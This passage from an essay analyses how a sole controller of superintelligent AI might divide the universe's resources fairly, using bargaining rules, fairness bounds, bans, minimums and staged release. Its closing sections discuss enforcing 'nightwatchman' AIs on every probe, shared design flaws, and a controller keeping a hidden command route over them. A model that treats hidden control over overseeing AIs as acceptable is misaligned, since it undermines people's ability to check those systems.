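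A controller that grants shares can include everyone alive, which is far more people than the model requires. The ratio of bodhisattvas to rivals then matters more than the number of recipients. The model also depends on the auction to allocate distant galaxies to the people who want them. If the controller gave everyone an equal slice of distant space, nobody traded, and 1 in 10,000 people were bodhisattvas, the bodhisattvas would hold 0.0001 of it instead of half. A Nash bargain between people produces much the same division as the auction. In the three-view case, with Growth as the bodhisattvas and Shrine as the rivals, it gives Growth 6/(4 + 6) of the 99 units that Home doesn't need.

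The danger from destroyers applies less here, because a controller can give away galaxies without giving away the means to destroy everyone else's. It therefore has little reason to stop at 10,000 recipients. The benefits of argument among equals may not fully apply either, because recipients who still depend on the controller for their share have a reason to flatter it. They may speak freely only once the controller can no longer take the share back. A controller that gave shares to 10,000 employees of its own company would also get much less diversity than the model assumes.

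### Bounded views, unbounded views and serious harms

The model includes only linear views and assigns no negative value to cruelty. Moorhouse and MacAskill cover more kinds of view and ask whether trade would lead to a mostly great future if only a minority of people (at least about one in a million) held the right view and acted on it. They assume that people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

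A view is bounded above if it holds that there is a limit to how good the future can be. Some bounded views add goods and bads together before applying a limit, while others apply a separate limit to each.

| The right view | Is a mostly great future likely? |
|---|---|
| Bounded above, goods and bads counted together, bads not much weightier | Likely |
| Bounded above, goods and bads counted together, bads much weightier | Unlikely |
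| Bounded above, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely |
| Unbounded above, bads not much weightier | Uncertain |
| Unbounded above, bads much weightier | Unlikely |

To see why the third row is true, suppose that all the good in the universe can add at most 1 to the total value, and all the bad can subtract at most 1. A civilisation that spans billions of galaxies will probably reach both limits, so the total will be 0. If bads have no limit, or a much larger one than goods, the total will probably be negative.

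The result in the fourth row depends on how compatible the right view is with its rivals. A mostly great future is plausible if the same resources can satisfy several linear views, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think such overlap is unlikely. If nobody carries out destructive threats, the future falls short of mostly great only according to linear views.

The three-view case excludes threats, and its scores fit this pattern. Every rule that guarantees Home a small share satisfies it fully, while Growth and Shrine have to split the rest. Including serious harms could change the comparison completely. If resources used to create misery do a hundred times as much harm as they could do good, as in the earlier example, using one unit this way lowers Growth's score by a full point. Growth's adherents would rather give up all 49.5 of their units from the Nash bargain than let that happen. If the right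 view is like this, preventing cruelty matters more than choosing among the rules. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue for preventing destructive threats even if that requires considerable sacrifice.

They also warn that some ways of making decisions could prevent the best futures. A majority might ban things that it doesn't value but a minority values highly. Home's 90 adherents could ban monuments without losing anything themselves, and Shrine's score would then be 0 under every rule.

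### The cost of fairness in the worst case

Nash's formula reaches the maximum average in the three-view case, but it might do worse in other cases. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) calculates its worst-case price of fairness, which is the percentage by which a fair solution falls short of the highest achievable total score. The main result applies when each party's best outcome is worth 1, no score can fall below a fallback of 0, and the parties can mix any two outcomes, for example by lottery.

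A Nash bargain between two views that meet these conditions loses at most (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7 per cent, of the best possible average. With three views, it loses at most one sixth.

In one case that reaches this limit, the same resources can fully satisfy two views, but a third view needs separate resources. Giving all 100 units to the first two views produces scores of 1, 1 and 0. Nash's formula gives one-third of the units to the third view, so the scores are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, and the total falls from 2 to 1.67. Many people would consider this loss reasonable because it avoids leaving one view with nothing.

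Giving each value system an equal share guarantees much less of the attainable value. If one hybrid good could fully satisfy three linear views, but each view's share went to a separate good, each view would get a third of the value it could have had.

The guarantee for Nash's formula weakens as the number of parties grows. The maximum loss is 47 per cent with ten parties and 81 per cent with a hundred. The guarantee also weakens if some parties have much more at stake than others and the controller counts that difference. With three parties, the maximum loss then approaches two-thirds as one party's stakes grow. Supporters of growth could cite this result, but they would first have to persuade the controller that it can compare stakes across views.

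Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020), in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, study the cost when people share a budget among m projects. Each person approves some of the projects, and their score is the fraction of the budget that goes to those projects. The highest total always comes from spending everything on the most popular project. A minimal fairness condition, individual fair share, requires that with n people, at least 1/n of the budget goes to projects each person approves. They prove the following results:

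- For every m of at least 2, there is a case in which no division that meets individual fair share achieves more than 2/√m of the highest total.
- Nash's formula always achieves at least 2/√m − 2/m of it.
- The conditional utilitarian rule, which spends each person's portion on the most popular of their own approved projects, has the same guarantee.
- The egalitarian rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, guarantees only 1/m.

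With 100 projects, Nash's formula guarantees at least 18 per cent of the highest attainable total, and the egalitarian rule guarantees 1 per cent. No rule that meets individual fair share can guarantee more than 20 per cent.

One worst-case example has 110 people and 101 projects. Ten people want the same project, and each of the other 100 wants a different one. Spending everything on the shared project fully satisfies ten people, for a total of 10. Individual fair share reserves 100/110 of the budget for the other projects, which reduces the total to about 1.8. The drop is so large because nobody approves more than one project. Nash's formula also meets much stronger conditions that protect groups, so a controller can protect groups as well as individuals without accepting a much worse guarantee.

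A controller could accept somewhat less fairness to get a higher total. Nash's formula maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's scores. Michorzewski and colleagues also study a rule that maximises the sum of the square roots. With a million projects, the square-root rule guarantees at least 0.5 per cent of the highest total, while Nash's formula can't guarantee more than 0.2 per cent. But if a tenth of the people all approve the same project, Nash's formula guarantees them an average score of at least 0.1, while the square-root rule guarantees only 0.01.

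Typical losses are much smaller. In simulations with 1,000 voters and either 10 or 50 projects, Nash's formula achieved 85 to 97 per cent of the highest total on average, depending on how the researchers generated voters' preferences. The conditional utilitarian rule achieved 92 to 99 per cent. But the simulated voters often approved several projects, which made compromise easier than it would be between Growth and Shrine.

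These totals also count satisfied people, so they favour popular projects. If all three views in the running example were linear, giving everything to Home would satisfy 90 people, and a Nash bargain between people would achieve about 91 per cent of that total. A controller that thinks the three views are equally likely to be right has no reason to prefer giving everything to Home, because the average over views is 0.33 either way.

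### Could a single set of values do better?

If Growth is right, a controller that imposes it captures all of the attainable value, which no rule that shares resources can do. Suppose the controller has credence c in Growth and splits its remaining credence equally between Home and Shrine. Imposing Growth then has an expected score of c, so it beats each alternative once c is high enough.

| Alternative | Imposing Growth is better if credence in it exceeds |
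|---|---|
| Equal shares per person | 36% |
| Equal shares per value system | 50% |
| Nash bargain between value systems | 60% |
| Nash bargain between people | 63% |
| 1 unit for Home and 99 for Growth | 98% |

The objection therefore works against equal shares per person, since a moderately confident controller can do better than that rule, but it is much weaker against the last option. If Home needed only a billionth of the resources, the controller would have to put the chance that Growth is wrong below about two in a billion before refusing Home its share. A controller that favoured Home would have even less reason to impose Home alone, since Home has no use for the other 99 units.

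The objection is stronger when the choice is between two linear views, because a controller that maximises expected score gives everything beyond Home's unit to whichever view it finds even slightly more likely. A good compromise can still change that choice. If the controller can build inhabited monuments worth 0.8 of a unit to each view, it should do so unless it is more than 80 per cent confident in Growth over Shrine.

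Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people shouldn't respond to moral disagreement by seeking power, but their argument doesn't apply to a sole controller, which already has all the power and could gain enormously from using it. They imagine someone with a billionth of all power who increases it a hundredfold. If people's values never converge, this raises the value of the future, by that person's standards, by only about one part in a million. The person could probably do more good by working to make the future safer or better in a world where many people do converge.

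The controller still has to ask how it could know that its values are right. Suppose they depend on its answers to ten independent questions, such as which experiences are best and how to weigh them against other goods. If it is 90 per cent sure of each answer, it should be only 35 per cent sure that all ten are right.

Some people expect a ruler's values to improve with time, because a basically decent person with no rivals to fear and a truthful AI adviser might become kinder and wiser over the centuries. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would follow the adviser's advice. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that they would spend the money differently after countless years of ethical reflection, and still buy the present. Great wealth doesn't seem to make people much more generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion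 a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away only about $50 billion.

In Forethought's model, if bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people, dividing the resources among everyone by auction captures half of the attainable value. A controller can therefore expect to do better by imposing its own values only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that it is a bodhisattva. If it starts with the same 1 in 10,000 chance as anyone else, it needs evidence about 10,000 times more likely to appear if it is a bodhisattva than if it isn't. Its own feeling of certainty is not such evidence, since rivals may feel just as certain. The required confidence is lower when rivals are more common. If they outnumber bodhisattvas by 99 to 1, the auction captures only 1 per cent of the attainable value, so a controller would need to be just over 1 per cent sure that it is a bodhisattva.

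## Combining rules and adding guarantees and bans

A controller can use several rules at once, so that one makes up for another's weakness. The addition that uses the fewest resources is a guaranteed minimum for satiable views.

### A guaranteed minimum

In the three-view case, the controller could set aside 1 unit for Home and hold an even draw between Growth and Shrine for the other 99. The expected scores are 1 for Home and 0.495 each for Growth and Shrine. The Nash bargain between value systems gives the same scores but requires more information.

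Even with the guarantee, if Home's adherents keep their claim to the other 99 units, any of those units they receive go unused. The table shows the average over views once Home has its 1 unit. Equal shares and a single draw produce the same figures.

| How the controller divides the other 99 units | Home takes part | Home stays out |
|---|---|---|
| By person | 0.366 | 0.663 |
| By value system | 0.553 | 0.663 |

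To keep Home's adherents out, the controller has to know who they are. It could find out by offering everyone a choice between a guaranteed good life, which takes one-ninetieth of a unit, and a ticket in a draw for everything else. Home's adherents have no use for galaxies and would lose their good life if they lost the draw, so they choose the guaranteed life. Growth's and Shrine's adherents choose tickets, because each of the ten tickets is worth 9.9 units on average. The draw is essential because Home's adherents might also accept a guaranteed share of 9.9 units, which would cover their needs and leave them something to sell.

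The choice is harsh on anyone who wants both a decent life and something grander, because they have to risk the first for a chance at the second. Giving all 100 people the minimum unconditionally would use only 1.11 units, but Home's adherents would then lose nothing by taking a ticket. A controller could guarantee part of people's comfort and put the rest at risk, though it would have to guess how much must be at risk to deter Home's adherents.

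Minimums can also make a draw safer for linear views. Suppose Growth and Shrine are each guaranteed 10 units and draw for the remaining 79. Their expected scores are still 0.495, but the loser now has 10 units, which it could lose by resisting the result. If Shrine needs at least 60 units for a single monument, however, its 10 units are useless unless it wins, and its expected score falls from 0.495 to 0.445.

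Guaranteeing resources to every registered satiable view would encourage people to split their views, since guarantees for 99 new views could use up all the remaining units. It is safer to guarantee resources to each person and require people to use their own share to provide for any copies.

### Banning some uses

A minimum protects people from getting too little, but not from what others do with their shares. Suppose the sadist is again the 101st person in the three-view case, and each unit used to create misery lowers Growth's score by one point. In a single draw among people, Growth has 6 chances in 101 of scoring 1 and one chance in 101 of scoring −100. Its expected score is −0.93, so its adherents would rather leave everything idle than hold the draw. An effective ban on torture raises the expected score to 0.06.

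Home and Shrine lose nothing from this ban. People with nearly any view could accept it, because hardly anyone needs torture to get what they want.

Other bans, such as a majority's ban on monuments, would take away everything a minority values. The controller might therefore ban a use only if it is worse than leaving the resources idle according to some view, but Home's adherents could then say that monuments defile the sky. The controller might also require that a ban take little from the people it restricts. That would protect Shrine's adherents, but it would also protect the sadist, who loses everything under a ban on torture. No purely formal test separates these two cases, so the controller has to judge the uses themselves. Some conflicts have a milder solution than a ban. If Home's adherents object only to monuments they can see, Shrine's adherents can build theirs in distant galaxies.

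The terms of a ban are also hard to define. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and a supplement considers how people might then govern space. The plan aims to prevent anyone from becoming a sole controller, but a controller could borrow from it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the team moved the space material out of the main text because they feared that galaxy auctions would put off Washington policymakers.

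The scenario has rules against slavery and torture, but its supplement says that working out the rules' precise bounds may take serious reflection by superintelligent AI. The questions it raises include which experiences count as negative and whether a bad experience is acceptable if a very good life requires it. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a team member said that AI systems might be able to solve nearly all such philosophical problems, and that using them to do so is basically right. The same person agreed that making AI this competent at philosophy may be very difficult.

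A controller that defines terms such as "slavery" can change the division without directly changing anyone's share. For example, someone could call it slavery to create people who want to look after the inhabited monuments. Banning the monuments on that ground would lower the scores of Growth and Shrine from 0.792 to 0.495 each. If the residents really are slaves, the ban is right and the higher scores were wrong.

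Rules against slavery and torture also leave out many other concerns, such as people making their own beliefs permanent. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion asked what would stop believers from telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful forever. The participant argued that among billions of believers, someone is bound to try it, and others would copy them to show their own loyalty. Another participant expected few people to do this and doubted that settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. That participant suggested a right to leave and a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. A right to leave would help little in a remote galaxy with no other society within reach.

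### Destroyers

Some uses of resources could ruin everyone's share. The destroyers in Forethought's model of moral diversity might start a wasteful race for space, or set off false vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Some might want such an outcome for its own sake, while others might only threaten it to win concessions and then misjudge the risk.

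If d is the chance that a powerholder is a destroyer, and p and q are still the chances of a bodhisattva and a rival, the expected fraction captured by N powerholders becomes

p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)ᴺ − (1 − p − q − d)ᴺ]

The first term in the brackets is the chance that there is no destroyer. The second is the chance that everyone is an easygoer, in which case nobody uses the distant galaxies. Adding people reduces both. The expression is highest when N is about ln[(p + q + d)/d]/(p + q). This formula gives the following results if bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people.

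| Destroyers | Best number of powerholders | Expected fraction captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,500 | 0.19 |
| 1 in a million | 26,500 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 100 million | 49,500 | 0.50 |

If a controller shares with everyone alive, the numbers are far larger than these. At a rate of 1 in a million, 8 billion people would include 8,000 destroyers. For a 90 per cent chance that none succeeds, each must have less than about a 1 in 76,000 chance of success, which is far lower than ordinary law enforcement achieves.

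Settling more star systems adds to the danger. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes Ord's point that 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent per century, the risk in each system would have to be below one in 10 trillion.

Forethought thinks disaster would most plausibly come from a destroyer who settles far away and prepares in secret. It expects other powerholders to foresee this and demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system.

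### An enforcing AI on every probe

Punishment is of little use across intergalactic distances, because news of a crime might take millions of years to reach even nearby galaxies. In August 2026 Forethought therefore proposed placing a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that enforces a short universal code, on every probe that leaves the solar system. The supplement to *AI 2040* had briefly mentioned the idea as a way to stop colonies from seizing other people's resources.

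Each nightwatchman would stay powerful enough to overrule anyone in its colony. It would monitor industrial growth, check any new superintelligent systems and inspect how people used their computers. Every probe leaving the colony would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman. The code would forbid stealing others' resources, destroying the universe and creating astronomical suffering. Nightwatchmen could also enforce contracts between distant parties and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. Enforcing contracts might matter as much to the division of resources as the bans do, because it would let people trade surplus resources after they had spread out.

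The code could change if everyone voted for a new prohibition, or if someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe. Voting only works over a limited distance, though, because distant settlements eventually can't send a signal home.

Forethought acknowledges serious drawbacks. A bad code might last forever. If it is too broad, it could block moral progress, and if it is too narrow or too easy to change, people will find ways around it. Surveillance would have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial site, which conflicts with some ideas of freedom and privacy. Nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. That would end the surveillance while containing most disasters, but it would not prevent suffering within a galaxy.

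Identical nightwatchmen could also share a fault. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, using a single design leaves a 1 per cent chance that every colony is exposed. Using a hundred independent designs raises the chance of at least one flawed design to 63 per cent, but on average only 1 per cent of colonies are exposed. Varied designs are therefore better against local cruelty, but a single design is better if one rogue colony could destroy everything.

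Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. A sole controller would find it especially hard to give such guarantees, because it would build the nightwatchmen itself. If the nightwatchmen accepted its updates, the controller would still have power over everything it had given away.

### Releasing resources in stages

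A controller that releases resources gradually can correct some of its mistakes. AI 2040 suggests distributing 10 per cent of resources immediately, 10 per cent after a century, 10 per cent after a millennium and so on.

Suppose the controller gives Home its unit and releases the other 99 in ten rounds of 9.9. It wrongly believes that Shrine's adherents want almost nothing, so it gives each round to Growth. If it discovers the mistake after five rounds, Growth holds 49.5 units and Shrine can receive the remaining 49.5. After six rounds, Growth holds 59.4, and the controller can no longer equalise the shares without taking units back from Growth.

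Early recipients could use their resources to win later rounds. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. Those resources could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Even a modest advantage can build up. Suppose the first round is split 60–40 in Growth's favour, and each later round is divided in proportion to the square of what each side holds, because large holders have more than proportional influence. After ten rounds, Growth has about 84 units and Shrine 15, instead of the 59.4 and 39.6 they would have if every round were split 60–40. If the controller divides each round by headcount, early recipients could also increase their share by creating loyal people between rounds.

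Fixing the later shares in advance prevents this but also prevents corrections. A reasonable compromise is to fix them by default and allow changes only for stated reasons, such as proof that the controller misread a view. Someone other than the largest holders should decide whether the proof is good enough. If the controller decides, recipients will have to please it for as long as the rounds continue.

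Waiting also has a downside, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. One critic of *AI 2040* would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of the same thickness to a later contest or civic process. The first shell contains less than a billionth of the reachable stars, so almost all of them would be left for later rounds. The plan would need many rounds, and nobody could be allowed to set out for a shell before its round.

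### A portion for altruists

The epilogue of *AI 2040* describes a plan that gives 10 per cent of resources to people who behaved altruistically, a limited version of Hubinger's reward for past contribution. The supplement raises the concern that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the rise of superintelligence competing for advantage instead of cooperating to reduce its risks. A reward for good conduct might encourage them to cooperate.

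A critic replies that people who fear permanent inequality will try to accumulate wealth rather than behave well in the hope of a reward, and that they could easily game any measure of altruism. The portion also gives the controller another way to favour its friends. If the controller reserves 9.9 of the 99 units for altruists and decides that Growth's adherents qualify, an even division becomes 54.45 to 44.55 in Growth's favour. The reward would be more credible if independent judges applied criteria published well beforehand, but published criteria are also easier to game.

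### Shares that cannot be sold

In the epilogue, people can trade their claims to space for assets on Earth, so those who were rich before advanced AI end up with much of the cosmos. The critic argues that unequal shares would affect lifespans as well as luxuries. Someone with a thousand galaxies has about a thousand times as much usable energy as someone with one, and could use it to live about a thousand times as long. The critic compares the plan to privatisation in Russia after the Soviet Union, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control within a decade.

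How far this would go depends on the price. By a rough estimate, a typical galaxy would cost $250 to $25,000 in today's money. At the lower price, all of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach would cost $5 trillion, less than a third of what billionaires own. At the higher price, they would cost about as much as all the assets in the world. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that all the money on Earth could persuade more than a small minority to sell, even among people who care little about their galaxies.

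The supplement considers a waiting period before people can sell their shares. The critic would ban selling them altogether, as well as using them as collateral or leasing them for a thousand years. Some countries already restrict transfers of this kind, for example by banning organ sales or stopping people from signing away their pension rights.

One objection is that this blocks useful exchange. In the three-view case with equal shares per person, a complete ban on transfers would keep the average at 0.367, while trade could raise it to 0.663. The critic expects nearly everyone to find some use for their share, even if they only mine it and send the output home. That may be true of many people, but the output would add little for someone who already has all they want.

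A narrower ban would keep most of the benefit. The controller could make only the guaranteed minimum unsellable. Home's adherents would lose nothing, because they need it anyway. The controller could also let people swap resources in space for other resources in space, but not for wealth they held before the division. Growth and Shrine could then exchange their halves of two regions and raise their scores from 0.5 to 0.9. People would try to evade the restriction through gifts and side payments, so it would probably slow the concentration of ownership without stopping it.

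These schemes all assume that ownership will still be respected. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that this is naive, because many of the goals a superintelligent AI might have would lead to human extinction. Even if the AI obeys a sole controller, a claim to a galaxy holds only as long as the controller is willing to honour it.

### An order of steps

A controller could set bans and minimums before the bargain so that nobody can use cruelty or another person's basic needs as leverage.

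1. **Publish the rule and close the list of claimants.** The controller names the parties, their weights and a fallback of nothing for anyone, and uses a cut-off date that has already passed. This fails if its AI has already predicted the result of every rule and it has picked the one that suits it.
2. **Ban a short list of uses.** Torture and attempts to destroy the universe cost Home, Growth and Shrine nothing to give up. The step fails if the definitions are loose enough to cover monuments, or narrow enough for a sadist to evade.
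3. **Guarantee the minimum.** Home's adherents receive 1 unit, including the Earth, which they cannot sell, and give up their claim to the rest. The controller may set the minimum too low, or people may later come to want much more.
4. **Look for hybrid and shared goods.** Delegates for each view propose options. If inhabited monuments are possible, all 99 remaining units go to them and Growth and Shrine score 0.792 each. Either side may exaggerate its dislike of the compromise to get a better one.
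5. **Bargain over what remains.** Without a hybrid good, Nash's formula with equal weights gives Growth and Shrine 49.5 units each. If Growth's adherents have registered two doctrines and each has full weight, they get 66.
6. **Draw lots for anything the parties can't share.** This could settle who gets a star that both want whole. The controller could rig the draw unless outsiders help to produce the random number and can check it.
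7. **Release the shares in rounds.** Default shares are fixed, and independent judges can correct proven errors. Early recipients may capture the judges, and the judges may find an error only after most of the units have gone.
8. **Hand over enforcement.** Nightwatchmen with a fixed, narrow code protect the division, and the controller gives up the ability to change them. If it keeps a hidden way to command them, it can undo every earlier step, and the recipients may have no means of finding out until it does.
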